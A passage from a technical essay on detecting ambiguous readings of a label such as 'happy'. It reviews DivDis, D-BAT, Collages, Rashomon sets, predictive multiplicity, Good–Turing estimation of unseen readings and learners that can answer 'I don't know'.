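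Clustering would face another difficulty in separating smiling from pleasure. The shop assistant's polite smile probably looks much more like a pleased smile than like an unsmiling but contented face, so a program that groups similar images would tend to put the two smiles together. By contrast, a smiling face with "SAD" printed on it looks plainly different from one with "HAPPY" printed on it.

Another comment was that a contestant could cut each image in two, then train one classifier on the part with the word and another on the part with the face, using the same labels for both. Ordinary training would then be enough. The benchmark's creators replied that they would ask people not to cheat in this way, because it relies on the contestant's own knowledge of what the features are.

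Holtman agreed that this would be cheating in a test of general ability, but said he would want any company selling him a safety system to build in as much knowledge of the subject as possible. The company answered that it also expected engineers to use such knowledge, and that it meant HappyFaces as a toy model of something that would run on top of their work and catch unexpected ambiguities after a system is in use. Holtman accepted this description.

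The company's defence is reasonable, because engineers can crop out only a cue they have already noticed. But cropping works on HappyFaces because each feature has its own part of the picture. A smile and the fainter signs of pleasure occur in the same face, and sometimes in the same muscles, so even a developer who knows exactly which two readings to look for can't separate them by cropping.

Another commenter suggested filtering the bird dataset to make its correlation perfect, which would give an equally hard but more natural test. Lee and colleagues' version of the bird test does this, but it has no labels about emotion.

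### The same design with a harder feature

EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023) was a contest held in France. EffiSciences named the HappyFaces post as its inspiration, but the contest used age instead of expression. Each image shows a young or old face with the word "young" or "old" on it. The face and word always match in the 20,000 labelled images. The roughly 70,000 unlabelled images contain all four combinations in equal numbers, so the mix rate is 50%, the rate at which DivDis should do best.

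DivDis, which the organisers offered as a benchmark, classified age correctly on 64% of the unlabelled images after training on a subset of the data. A classifier that relied only on the word would score 50%. DivDis reached 97% on a practice version that replaced age with hair colour, which EffiSciences describes as much simpler to classify.

The 64% figure could mean that the classifier got every matching image right but only 28% of the cross cases, in which case it still mostly followed the printed word. Or its mistakes could have been spread evenly, in which case it had largely stopped relying on the word but was poor at classifying age. Either way, it fell far short of separating the features, though more data and better tuning might have helped.

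The contrast with hair colour is the more useful result for studying happiness, because it shows that the method can do well when the second feature is easy to see and badly when it is subtle, even at a favourable mix rate. Pleasure is probably subtler than age, which affects the whole face.

The rules barred labelling images by hand and using extra datasets, but contestants could start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. One reader asked whether picking out the parts of that network that respond to faces and not to text would count as manual labelling. Doing so would apply a version of the cropping trick inside the network. Human knowledge of the features can thus enter a method in ways that are hard to police, which makes it harder to tell how much of a success is due to the training objective.

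### Smiling as the unwanted cue

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on faces without printed words, using CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled for 40 attributes such as wavy hair. In one task, the classifier had to learn the label "attractive" from photographs in which smiling predicted that label perfectly. The unlabelled photographs included attractive people who weren't smiling and smiling people the annotators hadn't found attractive.

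As in the bird experiment, DivDis trained two heads and used 16 extra labels to choose one. That head had an average accuracy of 79.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 73.1% and 41.1% for an ordinary network. Dropping the balance term made no real difference.

The ordinary network seems to have relied on a mixture of smiling and other cues, because a perfect smile detector would have scored 0% on both groups of cross cases. DivDis moved the chosen head towards attractiveness, but part of the improvement may have other causes. Lee and colleagues also tried group DRO, a method that gives extra weight to whichever group of labelled examples the network currently classifies worst. Group DRO uses no unlabelled photographs, and the labelled data here contained no cross cases. It still raised worst-group accuracy to 61.3%, achieving about three quarters of DivDis's gain over ordinary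 training.

The researchers built three more tasks from other pairs of attributes in the same collection.

| Label | Attribute that always matched it | Ordinary network, average | Ordinary network, worst group | DivDis, average | DivDis, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Smiling | 73.1% | 41.1% | 79.5% | 68.5% |
| Mouth slightly open | Wearing lipstick | 70.9% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
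| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 63.9% | 23.0% | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 87.0% | 71.9% | 80.6% | 67.1% |

DivDis helped on three pairs but did worse than ordinary training on wavy hair and high cheekbones. Success with one pair of facial attributes is therefore weak evidence about another, and DivDis could do better or worse than ordinary training on smiling and pleasure. The average for attractiveness is fairly modest, perhaps partly because attractiveness is a matter of taste. Even a classifier that ignored smiles would probably disagree with the annotators fairly often.

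The experiment differs from HappyFaces in what it measures. Lee and colleagues report how well the chosen head predicted "attractive", but not whether the other head had learned "smiling", so that head could have learned some third feature. Their result shows that a network can rely less on smiles when another visible feature also fits the labels, but not that the two heads recovered two meanings.

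The experiment isn't strictly a test of an affect label either, since "attractive" does not describe how anyone feels. The smile is only a distraction. A direct test would label people "happy" and check whether one head's predictions tracked the smile and the other's tracked the feeling.

### Why separating a smile from a feeling is a different task

In all of these experiments, both features are visible. People can see whether the word is "SAD", whether the hair is blond and whether the mouth is smiling, and the attractiveness labels also came from what people could see in photographs. Aligned AI calls the classifier that follows the smile an "emotion classifier", but it would give the same label to a person who smiles on request as to one who smiles because they are pleased. HappyFaces separates an expression from a word and the CelebA task separates an expression from attractiveness, but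 neither separates an expression from a feeling.

We can use the HappyFaces scoring rule to work out how much harder that would be. Suppose the new test set is the earlier collection of 100 photographs, with 25 for each combination of smiling and pleasure, and that pleasure leaves no trace in these images, so polite and pleased smiles look the same. One classifier can still detect every smile. The other can't detect pleasure, so on average it will classify half the people correctly, whatever rule it follows. The best expected score is therefore (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

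A method that scores 0.75 on HappyFaces has failed to separate the features, but in the imagined test 0.75 is the best any method could be expected to do. A developer who got this result would not know whether to improve the training objective or look for different data.

Feelings often do leave some trace. If the best possible classifier could judge pleasure correctly from 70% of the photographs, the highest score would be 0.85, still below the company's target of 0.9. Other material might allow a higher score, since a video shows how a smile begins and fades, and a recorded conversation contains both the words and the tone of voice.

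When the trace is weak, the heads are also more likely to disagree based on the background or lighting instead of pleasure. This failure could be detected in HappyFaces because the word and the expression in every validation image were known. To detect it for feelings, a developer would need to know what the people in the photographs felt, which outside annotators cannot reliably judge.

An experiment on felt pleasure would therefore need reports from the people themselves, made at or near the time of the picture or recording. None of the tests above had them. Some suitable material exists for speech, since El-Tawil and colleagues had both observers' judgements of emotion and the speakers' own reports. Researchers could use recordings on which observers and speakers agree as labelled data and a mixture of all the recordings as unlabelled data, withholding the speakers' reports on the mixture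 until the end. They could then check whether one head predicts what observers hear and the other predicts what speakers say they felt. They would also need to train an ordinary classifier directly on the speakers' reports, to check whether the recordings contain enough information to predict them.

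## How many readings do the methods miss, and does adding classifiers help?

HappyFaces has only two planted features, so a method that finds one can miss at most one. To count misses, researchers need data with more features, all known in advance. Teney and colleagues built such a dataset, called Collages, by combining pictures from four existing collections.

### Four features that predict the same label

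A collage is a square of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number from a street photograph, an item of clothing, and a colour photograph of an animal or vehicle. Each picture shows one of two things, such as one of two digits. In the labelled data, all four pictures match the label, so a classifier can get every label right by using any one of them. In the test data, the pictures vary independently. Each classifier gets a separate score for each of the four pictures, measuring how often its answers match that picture.

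Some parts are harder to recognise than others. When Teney and colleagues trained a small network on data in which only one part predicted the label, it reached 99.7% on digits, 89.7% on house numbers, 77.4% on clothing and 68.7% on colour photographs. These figures serve as upper bounds for methods that have to find the parts unaided. Guessing scores 50%, so 66% is a good result for colour photographs and a poor one for digits. The share of the possible gain over guessing allows a fairer comparison:

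(accuracy − 50) / (upper bound − 50)

With four heads, DivDis reached 75.1% on house numbers. That is 25.1 points above 50%, or 63% of the possible 39.7. The table gives each accuracy with this share in brackets. Each figure comes from the classifier that did best on that part. The gradient method is Teney and colleagues' older approach, which separates the classifiers' input gradients.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Colour photograph |
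|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% (100%) | 50.0% (0%) | 51.2% (4%) | 50.1% (1%) |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% (97%) | 66.5% (42%) | 62.5% (46%) | 51.5% (8%) |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% (99%) | 75.1% (63%) | 66.1% (59%) | 53.4% (18%) |
| Gradient method, 8 classifiers | 97.3% (95%) | 82.1% (81%) | 59.6% (35%) | 55.8% (31%) |
| Gradient method, 16 classifiers | 96.6% (94%) | 72.1% (56%) | 64.6% (53%) | 58.4% (45%) |
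| Gradient method, 96 classifiers | 95.8% (92%) | 84.7% (87%) | 71.7% (79%) | 61.7% (63%) |

All 32 ordinary networks relied on the digit and missed the other three parts. DivDis did much better, but even with four heads for four features it recovered less than a fifth of the possible gain on colour photographs.

The number of features that DivDis missed depends on how much of the gain a head must achieve for a feature to count as found. At half the gain, four heads missed one feature and two heads missed three. At 80%, four heads missed three, and even 96 gradient classifiers missed two. The higher standard seems more sensible for someone who wants to know what a head has learned. The best DivDis head for house numbers still gave the wrong answer on a quarter of the images.

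The two-head result also shows that a head can mix features. A head that matches the digit on 98.1% of the test images can match the house number on at most 51.9%, because the two parts vary independently. The scores of 66.5% on house numbers and 62.5% on clothing must therefore both come from the other head, unless the heads behaved differently in different runs. A classifier can score fairly high on several features without following any one of them. For example, a majority vote of three independent features would match each of them 75% of the time.

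Adding classifiers clearly helped the gradient method, but it took many of them. Going from 8 to 96 roughly doubled the share of the gain on clothing and on colour photographs. The score on house numbers was lower with 16 classifiers than with 8, but it also varied by about 10 points between runs. Many of the extra classifiers relied on parts that others had already covered. Teney and colleagues report that even in large sets, more of the classifiers relied on digits and clothing than on the other two parts.

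Lee and colleagues point out that four DivDis heads do about as well as 8 or 16 gradient classifiers. But DivDis also had unlabelled collages in which all four parts varied independently, so every pair of features had a mix rate of 0.5, which suits DivDis best. When Lee and colleagues ran the gradient method with 16 classifiers, it reached 86.3% on house numbers and 60.8% on colour photographs, well above DivDis on both. When they doubled the height and width of the images, however, the gradient method found only the digit, while DivDis with four heads still scored 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing.

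Lee and colleagues say that using the correct number of heads is crucial. Collages needs four, because its designers put four pictures in each image. The earlier list has five readings of "happy" and may be incomplete.

### Twenty heads on a plane

For a much simpler problem, Lee and colleagues returned to their points on a plane, where only the upper left and lower right quarters had labelled points, and trained DivDis with 20 heads instead of two. Each head could only draw a straight line between the classes, and together the 20 lines covered the whole range of straight lines that fit the labelled data.

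This range is small because the two labelled quarters touch at the centre of the plane. Any straight line that separates them must pass through the centre, so only its angle can vary, from horizontal to vertical. Twenty evenly spaced lines across that range would be less than five degrees apart. A network that classifies photographs can vary in thousands of ways at once, and no practical number of heads could cover those variations as densely.

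Heads can also cover the range without each matching a reading. If a developer cared about the two coordinates, only the horizontal and vertical lines would match a reading, and the other 18 heads would be blends. Extra heads can only be blends in this problem. On evenly spread points, the horizontal and vertical lines are the only two in the range whose answers are independent, so any third line must partly repeat one of them.

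With three coordinates, more readings are possible. Lee and colleagues trained sets of two, three and five classifiers and measured how strongly each classifier's answers correlated with each coordinate. Ordinary networks, trained separately, all used a roughly equal mixture of the three. Each DivDis head came much closer to relying on a single coordinate.

### From two hypotheses to 64

Lee and colleagues used two heads in most of their experiments. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) objected that DivDis and D-BAT could not do well on Collages because each learned only two models. They also said that their experiments on real images suggested far more than two predictive features. The obvious remedy is to train more classifiers.

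Benoit and colleagues tested this remedy on the bird pictures with complete correlation and on Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday object. The labelled Office-Home images were product pictures and clip art, and the test images were ordinary photographs. For each method, they took the network that had worked second best with two hypotheses and checked whether more hypotheses would let it match the best network. The table gives the score of the best hypothesis in each set, measured by worst-group accuracy for birds and average accuracy for objects.

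| Data and method | 2 hypotheses | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Birds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Objects, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Objects, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

Adding more hypotheses made almost no difference. The D-BAT scores can't fall as models are added, because the earlier models stay in the set. But on birds, the third, fourth and fifth models each scored only about 45%, well below the second.

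The D-BAT loss may explain this. Suppose the first model gives a probability of 1 that the shop assistant is happy, and the second gives a probability of 0. With two possible labels, a third model can't disagree with both. If it gives "happy" a probability of p, its two disagreement losses add up to −log(1 − p) − log(p), which is lowest when p is 0.5. D-BAT therefore pushes the third model towards 0.5 on the photographs where the first two readings differ. With 65 labels, a third model can easily disagree with both, and the later models scored about as well as the second on the objects. This explanation fits the results, but Benoit and colleagues did not test it.

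When DivDis was trained on the birds with very large sets of up to 64 heads, even the best head's worst-group accuracy declined. Benoit and colleagues suspect that the disagreement loss stops working properly beyond about eight heads because it is an average over all pairs. The arithmetic supports them. Sixty-four heads form 2,016 pairs, and each head belongs to only 63 of them, or one in 32, so the pressure on each head to differ is a thirty-second of what it would be in a set of two. The loss on the labelled data still counts in full for every head. Benoit and colleagues suggest using the most similar pair instead of the average, so the decline may be a fault in this loss rather than a limit on all such methods.

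These results seem to contradict Collages, where four DivDis heads beat two on every feature. The results differ largely because the researchers measured different things. Benoit and colleagues scored each set by its best hypothesis for one intended answer, the type of bird, so a third head that found some other feature would not have raised the score. Their experiments show that extra heads rarely help to find an intended reading that the first two missed, but not how many different readings the extra heads found.

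### Changing the network matters more

Benoit and colleagues got much larger effects by changing the network. They tried ten combinations of network design and pretraining, which is earlier training on another task. All the pretraining used ImageNet, either with its labels or with the images alone. The table shows six of these combinations, with results from the second model for D-BAT and the better of two heads for DivDis. ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and a vision transformer is a newer design that divides an image into patches.

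| Network | Pretraining | Birds, D-BAT | Birds, DivDis | Objects, D-BAT | Objects, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 15.0% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50 | images and labels | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50 | images only (MoCo-v2) | 36.1% | 49.4% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Vision transformer | images and labels | 57.2% | 22.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| Vision transformer | images only (DINO) | 47.6% | 11.2% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
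| Vision transformer | images only (MAE) | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.9% | 47.9% |

In each of the four columns, the best network beat the second-best by 10 to 21 points, and no network was best for both datasets. The vision transformer pretrained with labels was best for objects but scored only 22.7% on birds with DivDis. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict its score either.

Someone looking for readings of "happy" has no such scores for comparing networks, and could easily choose one that misses a reading another would have found.

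Accuracy also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues describe these data by their "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which the intended and unwanted hypotheses agree (one minus the mix rate). On images that pair digits with vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 points as this ratio moved away from the value that suits each method. Adding hypotheses or changing the weight on disagreement did not make up for the loss.

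On celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the intended answer, the effect was much weaker. D-BAT scored 84.6% at a mix rate of 1 and 82.8% at 0.5. A version of DivDis that trains its heads in sequence scored 84.8% and 86.1% at the same rates. Using the less suitable of these two rates lowered each method's score by less than two points. At a mix rate of 0, both scored about 74%.

The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues divided ten kinds of picture into two groups of five as the intended answer. They also used two other divisions of the same pictures. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple kind of network, learned one of these most easily, and a ResNet-18 learned the other most easily. The labelled data contained only pictures on which all three divisions agreed.

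In one set of unlabelled pictures, the intended answer was always the opposite of the one the MLP learned most easily and unrelated to the one the ResNet learned most easily. D-BAT scored 89.2% with the MLP and 56.7% with the ResNet. When the researchers swapped the networks' roles, so that the intended answer was the opposite of the ResNet's easiest answer and unrelated to the MLP's, D-BAT scored 55.4% with the MLP and 77.0% with the ResNet. D-BAT therefore finds the intended answer only if it is the opposite of what its first model learned. Two developers with the same labelled and unlabelled photographs of faces could presumably end up with different second readings of "happy" just because they had downloaded different networks.

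### Seven heads that all miss the intended reading

Benoit and colleagues prove that requiring more disagreement is not guaranteed, by itself, to make up for a badly chosen network. For N unlabelled inputs, they describe 2N − 1 heads, every two of which disagree on at least half of the inputs, while none matches the intended reading on more than half.

Four photographs are enough to see how the proof works. It uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half of the columns. One with four rows is

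+ + + +
+ + − −
+ − + −
+ − − +

Reversing every sign in each of the four rows gives four more rows, their negatives. Any two of these eight rows match in either two columns or none. Each column represents a photograph, with plus for "happy" and minus for "not happy". Any one of the eight rows can be the intended reading, and the other seven are then the heads.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photos on which it matches the intended reading |
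|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | happy | happy | not | not | |
| Head 1 | happy | happy | happy | happy | 2 |
| Head 2 | happy | not | happy | not | 2 |
| Head 3 | happy | not | not | happy | 2 |
| Head 4 | not | not | not | not | 2 |
| Head 5 | not | happy | not | happy | 2 |
| Head 6 | not | happy | happy | not | 2 |
| Head 7 | not | not | happy | happy | 0 |

Any two heads disagree on at least two of the four photographs, so the set is as varied as the condition requires. Yet no head does better than a coin toss at matching the intended reading. All seven could also fit the labelled data perfectly, because a flexible enough network can do so and still give any answers on other photographs. Reversing every sign in some columns of the table adapts the example to a different intended reading and leaves the number of disagreements between any two rows unchanged.

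The DivDis loss is stricter than this condition. It would penalise heads 1 and 4, and any head paired with its exact reverse. But heads 2 and 3 are perfectly independent and balanced, so a developer who trained two heads and got these would see the lowest possible loss on the unlabelled data, even though neither head would match the intended reading on more than half of the photographs.

Benoit and colleagues state the proposition for every N, but their proof needs a Hadamard matrix with N rows, which for N above 2 can exist only if N is a multiple of 4. For some other sizes the proposition is false. With three photographs, it would require six sets of answers (five heads plus the intended reading), any two of which differ on at least two photographs, but at most four sets can meet that condition. The version for more than two labels does include a restriction on size. The number of inputs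 must be a power of the number of labels, which must be prime.

The gap makes little practical difference, because leaving out a few photographs is usually enough to reach a size that works. Hadamard matrices exist for every power of 2 and for many other multiples of 4, including 100. So for the 100 photographs in the earlier examples, up to 199 heads could disagree with one another on at least half of the photographs and still all miss the intended reading.

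The proof shows that such heads exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Ordinary networks don't choose their answers from a Hadamard matrix, and DivDis and D-BAT have found intended features with only two hypotheses. Benoit and colleagues conclude that these methods succeed because the network's inductive bias happens to favour the intended answer. That also explains why the choice of network had such a large effect.

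### Why a reading stays hidden

The experiments suggest five ways a method can miss a reading. No one has measured how often each occurs with "happy", so the examples about happiness below are inferences.

Sometimes the unlabelled data contain no cross cases, which is probably why both methods lost about ten points or more on the celebrity photographs at a mix rate of 0. Suppose the inputs are short descriptions of people's lives, and one reading of "happy" requires a person to feel good and live decently. If nobody in the descriptions does anything seriously wrong, this reading gives the same answers as plain good feeling. Adding more heads could not separate the two readings, but adding a few dozen descriptions of people who feel good and behave badly might.

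A method can also miss a reading when the data includes the cross cases but the network has no feature for that reading. When Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis on the original bird data, worst-group accuracy was 81.3% with pretraining and 28.9% without it. A network pretrained on everyday objects may have useful features for teeth and open mouths but none for the slight tension in an anxious person's face. Its heads could then detect smiles but not a person's emotional condition. In DivDis the problem affects all the heads, because they share the same features. Life satisfaction is even harder, because a single photograph may contain almost no evidence of it. In that case, a better network wouldn't help either.

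A developer can also train too few heads. With two heads on Collages, DivDis recovered less than half of the possible gain on three of the four features. If one head follows smiles and the other follows felt pleasure, no head is left for life satisfaction, even if the inputs are long diary entries with plenty of evidence about it. This is the only cause that adding heads addresses directly.

There may be enough heads, but some of them blend several readings. Benoit and colleagues worked out how this happens on the plane, where the intended answer depends on one coordinate and the first classifier already uses the other. If the second classifier minimises the DivDis loss, the boundary it draws is off by an angle of

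arctan(2 − 1/m)

where m is the mix rate, between 0.5 and 1. The angle is 0 at a mix rate of 0.5, about 34 degrees at 0.75 and 45 degrees at 1, which is the diagonal mixture of both coordinates that Pagliardini and colleagues had found. In the same way, a head might call people happy if they look pleased enough, or relaxed enough, or a bit of both. The developer would see it disagree with the smile head and might take it for a pleasure detector, when it was really part pleasure and part emotional condition. More heads can help here, since Teney and colleagues suspect that small sets tend to produce such mixtures. But they also warn that in a set that is too large, several classifiers may each learn a different part of one good solution.

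Finally, heads can disagree by learning patterns that don't match anything people mean. Benoit and colleagues checked whether the hypotheses they found were random or systematic. They relabelled the images with a trained hypothesis's answers, trained two new networks on these labels from different starting points, and measured how often the new networks agreed on further images. Agreement is high only if the answers follow a pattern that networks can learn. On pictures of animals and vehicles, the networks agreed on 63% of images when the originally unlabelled images were given random labels, and on 83% when they were given the intended ones. For the hypotheses that D-BAT and DivDis had found, agreement was 82% and 81%, yet these hypotheses matched the intended answer on only 60% and 57% of the test images. The methods had evidently found real patterns other than the intended one.

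The intended answer in that experiment was again an arbitrary division of ten kinds of picture into two groups, and unsurprisingly no head found it. The bird data are a better test, because people distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Without pretraining, the result was the same. The hypotheses were at least as easy for networks to learn as the bird types, but their worst-group accuracy was below 30%.

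*Predicting is not Understanding* describes an even less useful kind of difference. Two classifiers can respond to different combinations of pixels and still give the same answer for every natural image, because the combinations that would make their answers differ never occur in natural images. To remove such differences, Teney and colleagues added a penalty for sensitivity to changes that natural images don't contain, such as changes in single isolated pixels. The penalty doesn't remove differences that affect how a model handles natural images but have no meaning. In one example, three models gave the same wrong answer to a question about whether a man in a picture was wearing glasses, and each relied on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues note that people may be unable to make sense of what such a model has learned.

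In photographs of faces, one head might respond to smiles that show teeth and another to smiles with the mouth closed. These heads could disagree about hundreds of photographs, but no one who calls a person happy means either one. Adding heads makes this problem worse, because someone has to look through the photographs on which each new head disagrees and decide whether that head matches a reading of "happy".

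## Can the number of unseen readings be estimated?

Every image in the Collages dataset contains four pictures, so researchers could count the ones a method missed, but nobody has a complete list of the readings of "happy". Researchers have developed ways to list every model that fits a dataset, to extrapolate from how often the same finding recurs, and to build classifiers that answer "I don't know". With these methods, a developer can measure how much the fitting models disagree, or estimate what more runs of the same method would find, but can't work out how many readings remain unseen.

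### Listing every model that fits

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type that scores nearly as well as the best one. If a developer could list the whole set for the photographs of pleased smilers, the list would include every reading that fits the photographs and can be expressed by that type of model.

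Such lists exist for small decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the person smiling?", and each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which gives the label. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, score each tree by

share of wrong labels + λ × number of leaves

where λ is a penalty that favours small trees. Lower scores are better. The Rashomon set contains all trees with a score of at most 1 + ε times the best, so ε = 0.1 allows scores up to 10% worse.

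The program TreeFARMS builds trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the score the tree would get if its remaining answers were as good as the data allow. If even that score is over the limit, the program discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it.

On a small test dataset called Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in the set. A method that samples good trees at random found 488 different trees in 46 seconds. Methods that fit trees to random parts of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from all these methods scored too badly to belong to the set. Xin and colleagues say that without the full list, they could not have known how much sampling missed. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, one setting produced a trillion trees.

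*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster program that usually recovers almost the whole set. It quickly estimates how good a tree could become after each possible question, and drops the questions that look hopeless.

A trillion trees represent fewer than a trillion meanings, though. The rule "happy only if smiling and pleased" gives two trees, one that tests for the smile first and one that tests for pleasure first. Other trees differ only in how they label a handful of odd cases.

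The count also grows with the amount of data. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) treats each possible set of answers for N records as one model and shows that, for large N, the size of the Rashomon set grows roughly as B to the power N, where B depends on the tolerance. If B were 1.1, 100 photographs would allow about 14,000 models and 200 photographs about 190 million, but the extra 100 photographs don't give "happy" any new meanings. If none of the available questions is about life satisfaction, none of the models will capture that reading, however many there are.

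### Measuring how much the models disagree

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures conflicts between models instead of counting them. It compares the classifier a developer plans to use with every competitor that is almost as accurate. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competitor gives a different answer. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the developer switched to a single competitor.

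Suppose the developer plans to use a smile detector on the earlier 100 photographs, with 25 for each combination of smiling and pleasure. If the only competitor detects pleasure, ambiguity and discrepancy are both 50%. If the competitors are "smiling and pleased" and "smiling or pleased", ambiguity is still 50% but discrepancy is only 25%, because each competitor disagrees with the smile detector on a different 25 photographs. With all three competitors, both measures are 50% again, so you can't tell from them whether there is one competitor or three.

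Together, the two measures give a minimum number of competing models. On the COMPAS reoffending data, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of people, and that the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. If no single competitor changes much more than 17%, at least three are needed to account for the 44%. But the three could reflect different mistakes rather than different meanings. Competing models have more room to disagree when the best model is less accurate, and predictions of reoffending are often wrong.

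Marx and colleagues calculate both measures on the training data, but this would be useless for the pleased smilers. They prove that discrepancy on that data is at most twice the best model's error rate plus the tolerance. If the best model makes no mistakes and its competitors are allowed none, this limit is zero. A developer would instead have to measure the conflicts on unlabelled photographs that include cross cases.

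Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set for neural networks, so researchers train many networks and keep the good ones. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) used 50 networks for each combination of medical dataset and network design. For *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained 100 networks at a time, varying the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best, but these disagreed more than the networks in the larger sets did. The number of good networks therefore does not reliably show even how much they disagree.

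Some approximations need less computation. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) reports a method that explores good models by randomly switching off parts of a network and runs up to 5,000 times faster than the alternatives. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) keeps every layer except the last fixed and looks for all the last layers that work well. This makes the problem manageable, but the last layers can only use features that the shared layers provide, as with DivDis heads.

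### Estimating unseen readings from repeats

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch animals in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. Alan Turing developed a standard tool for such problems while working on the Enigma code during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the formula, but Good later forgot the details.

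Suppose a developer trains 20 classifiers for "happy" on diary entries. Each run is independent, with a randomly chosen network and seed, and the developer can tell which reading each classifier follows.

| Reading | Number of runs that found it |
|---|---|
| Displayed expression | 11 |
| Felt pleasure | 5 |
| Good emotional condition | 2 |
| Life satisfaction | 1 |
| Feels good and lives decently | 1 |

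The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will find a new reading is f₁/n, where n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of readings found exactly once. Here it is 2/20, or 10%. This is sensible because, if we remove one run at a time, exactly two of the 20 runs have a reading that doesn't appear in the other 19.

A 10% chance could come from one missing reading that training finds in a tenth of runs, or from ten readings that it finds in a hundredth each. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) therefore treats the total probability of unseen kinds and their number as separate quantities. Ecologists often estimate the number with a formula called Chao1,

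k + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where k is the number of kinds seen and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. For the 20 runs it gives 5 + 4/2 = 7, which suggests at least two missing readings. But if one of the 11 runs that found displayed expression had found life satisfaction instead, the estimate would drop to 5.25. A sample of 20 runs is too small for a stable answer.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, applied this approach to the answers of language models. They typically sampled ten answers to a question, counted answers that imply each other as one meaning, and estimated how many meanings the model could produce. Ten answers are often too few to include every meaning. For example, if there are five possible meanings, and the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third one-third as often as the first,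 and so on, ten answers will miss about one meaning on average.

One of McCabe and colleagues' formulas, kn/(n − f₁), follows from the Good–Turing estimate if the share of meanings already seen equals their share of the total probability. On the diary example it gives 5.6, well below Chao1's 7. The formula returns only the number of meanings already seen when none occurs exactly once, and it divides by zero when every answer has a different meaning. They therefore combined it with another estimate based on how strongly the answers imply one another.

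The combined count was used to correct a measure of how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. In all 20 combinations of five language models and four sets of questions, the corrected measure came closer to the reference value than the two alternatives tested. However, the reference value came from 100 answers by the same model, so the test couldn't detect meanings that the model never produces.

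*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) also uses the Good–Turing estimate for generative models, and adds an estimate that each further sample lowers the chance of a new kind by 2f₂/n². In the diary example, one more run would lower that chance from 10% to about 9.5%, which could help the developer decide whether to continue.

All these estimates describe only the process that produced the sample. A reading that training can never reach has a probability of zero, so it adds nothing to the chance of finding something new. The 32 ordinary networks trained on Collages all relied on the digit, so f₁ is 0, and the formula kn/(n − f₁) gives a total of one feature when there are four. Training more networks the same way would only have made this wrong estimate look more certain.

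Varying the network and the training method could reveal more readings, but the developer would still not know which readings these changes could not reveal. Heads from a single DivDis run are also unsuitable because training pushes them to disagree, so they rarely repeat one another and the estimate would be too high.

The estimators may be more useful when applied to people's explanations of their labels. If a developer asked 200 annotators what they meant by "happy" and six each gave a meaning that nobody else gave, the next annotator from the same population would have about a 3% chance of giving another new meaning.

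### A learner that can answer "I don't know"

A developer who can't count the readings could still build a classifier that asks for help whenever they differ. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a framework for this called KWIK. The learner receives one input at a time and must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know" and then receive the correct label. A single wrong answer counts as failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen level and the number of "I don't know" outputs below a fixed limit, even if an opponent chooses the inputs.

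The simplest method works with a finite list of hypotheses and error-free labels. It answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it requests the label and removes every hypothesis that predicted a different one. Each request removes at least one hypothesis, so a list of H hypotheses leads to at most H − 1 requests.

Four rules fit the photographs of people who are smiling and pleased: "smiling", "pleased", "both" and "at least one". They disagree about the shop assistant, who is smiling but not pleased, so the learner requests a label for her. If the label is "not happy", only "pleased" and "both" remain. These two rules disagree about someone who is pleased but not smiling, so a label for such a person settles which is right.

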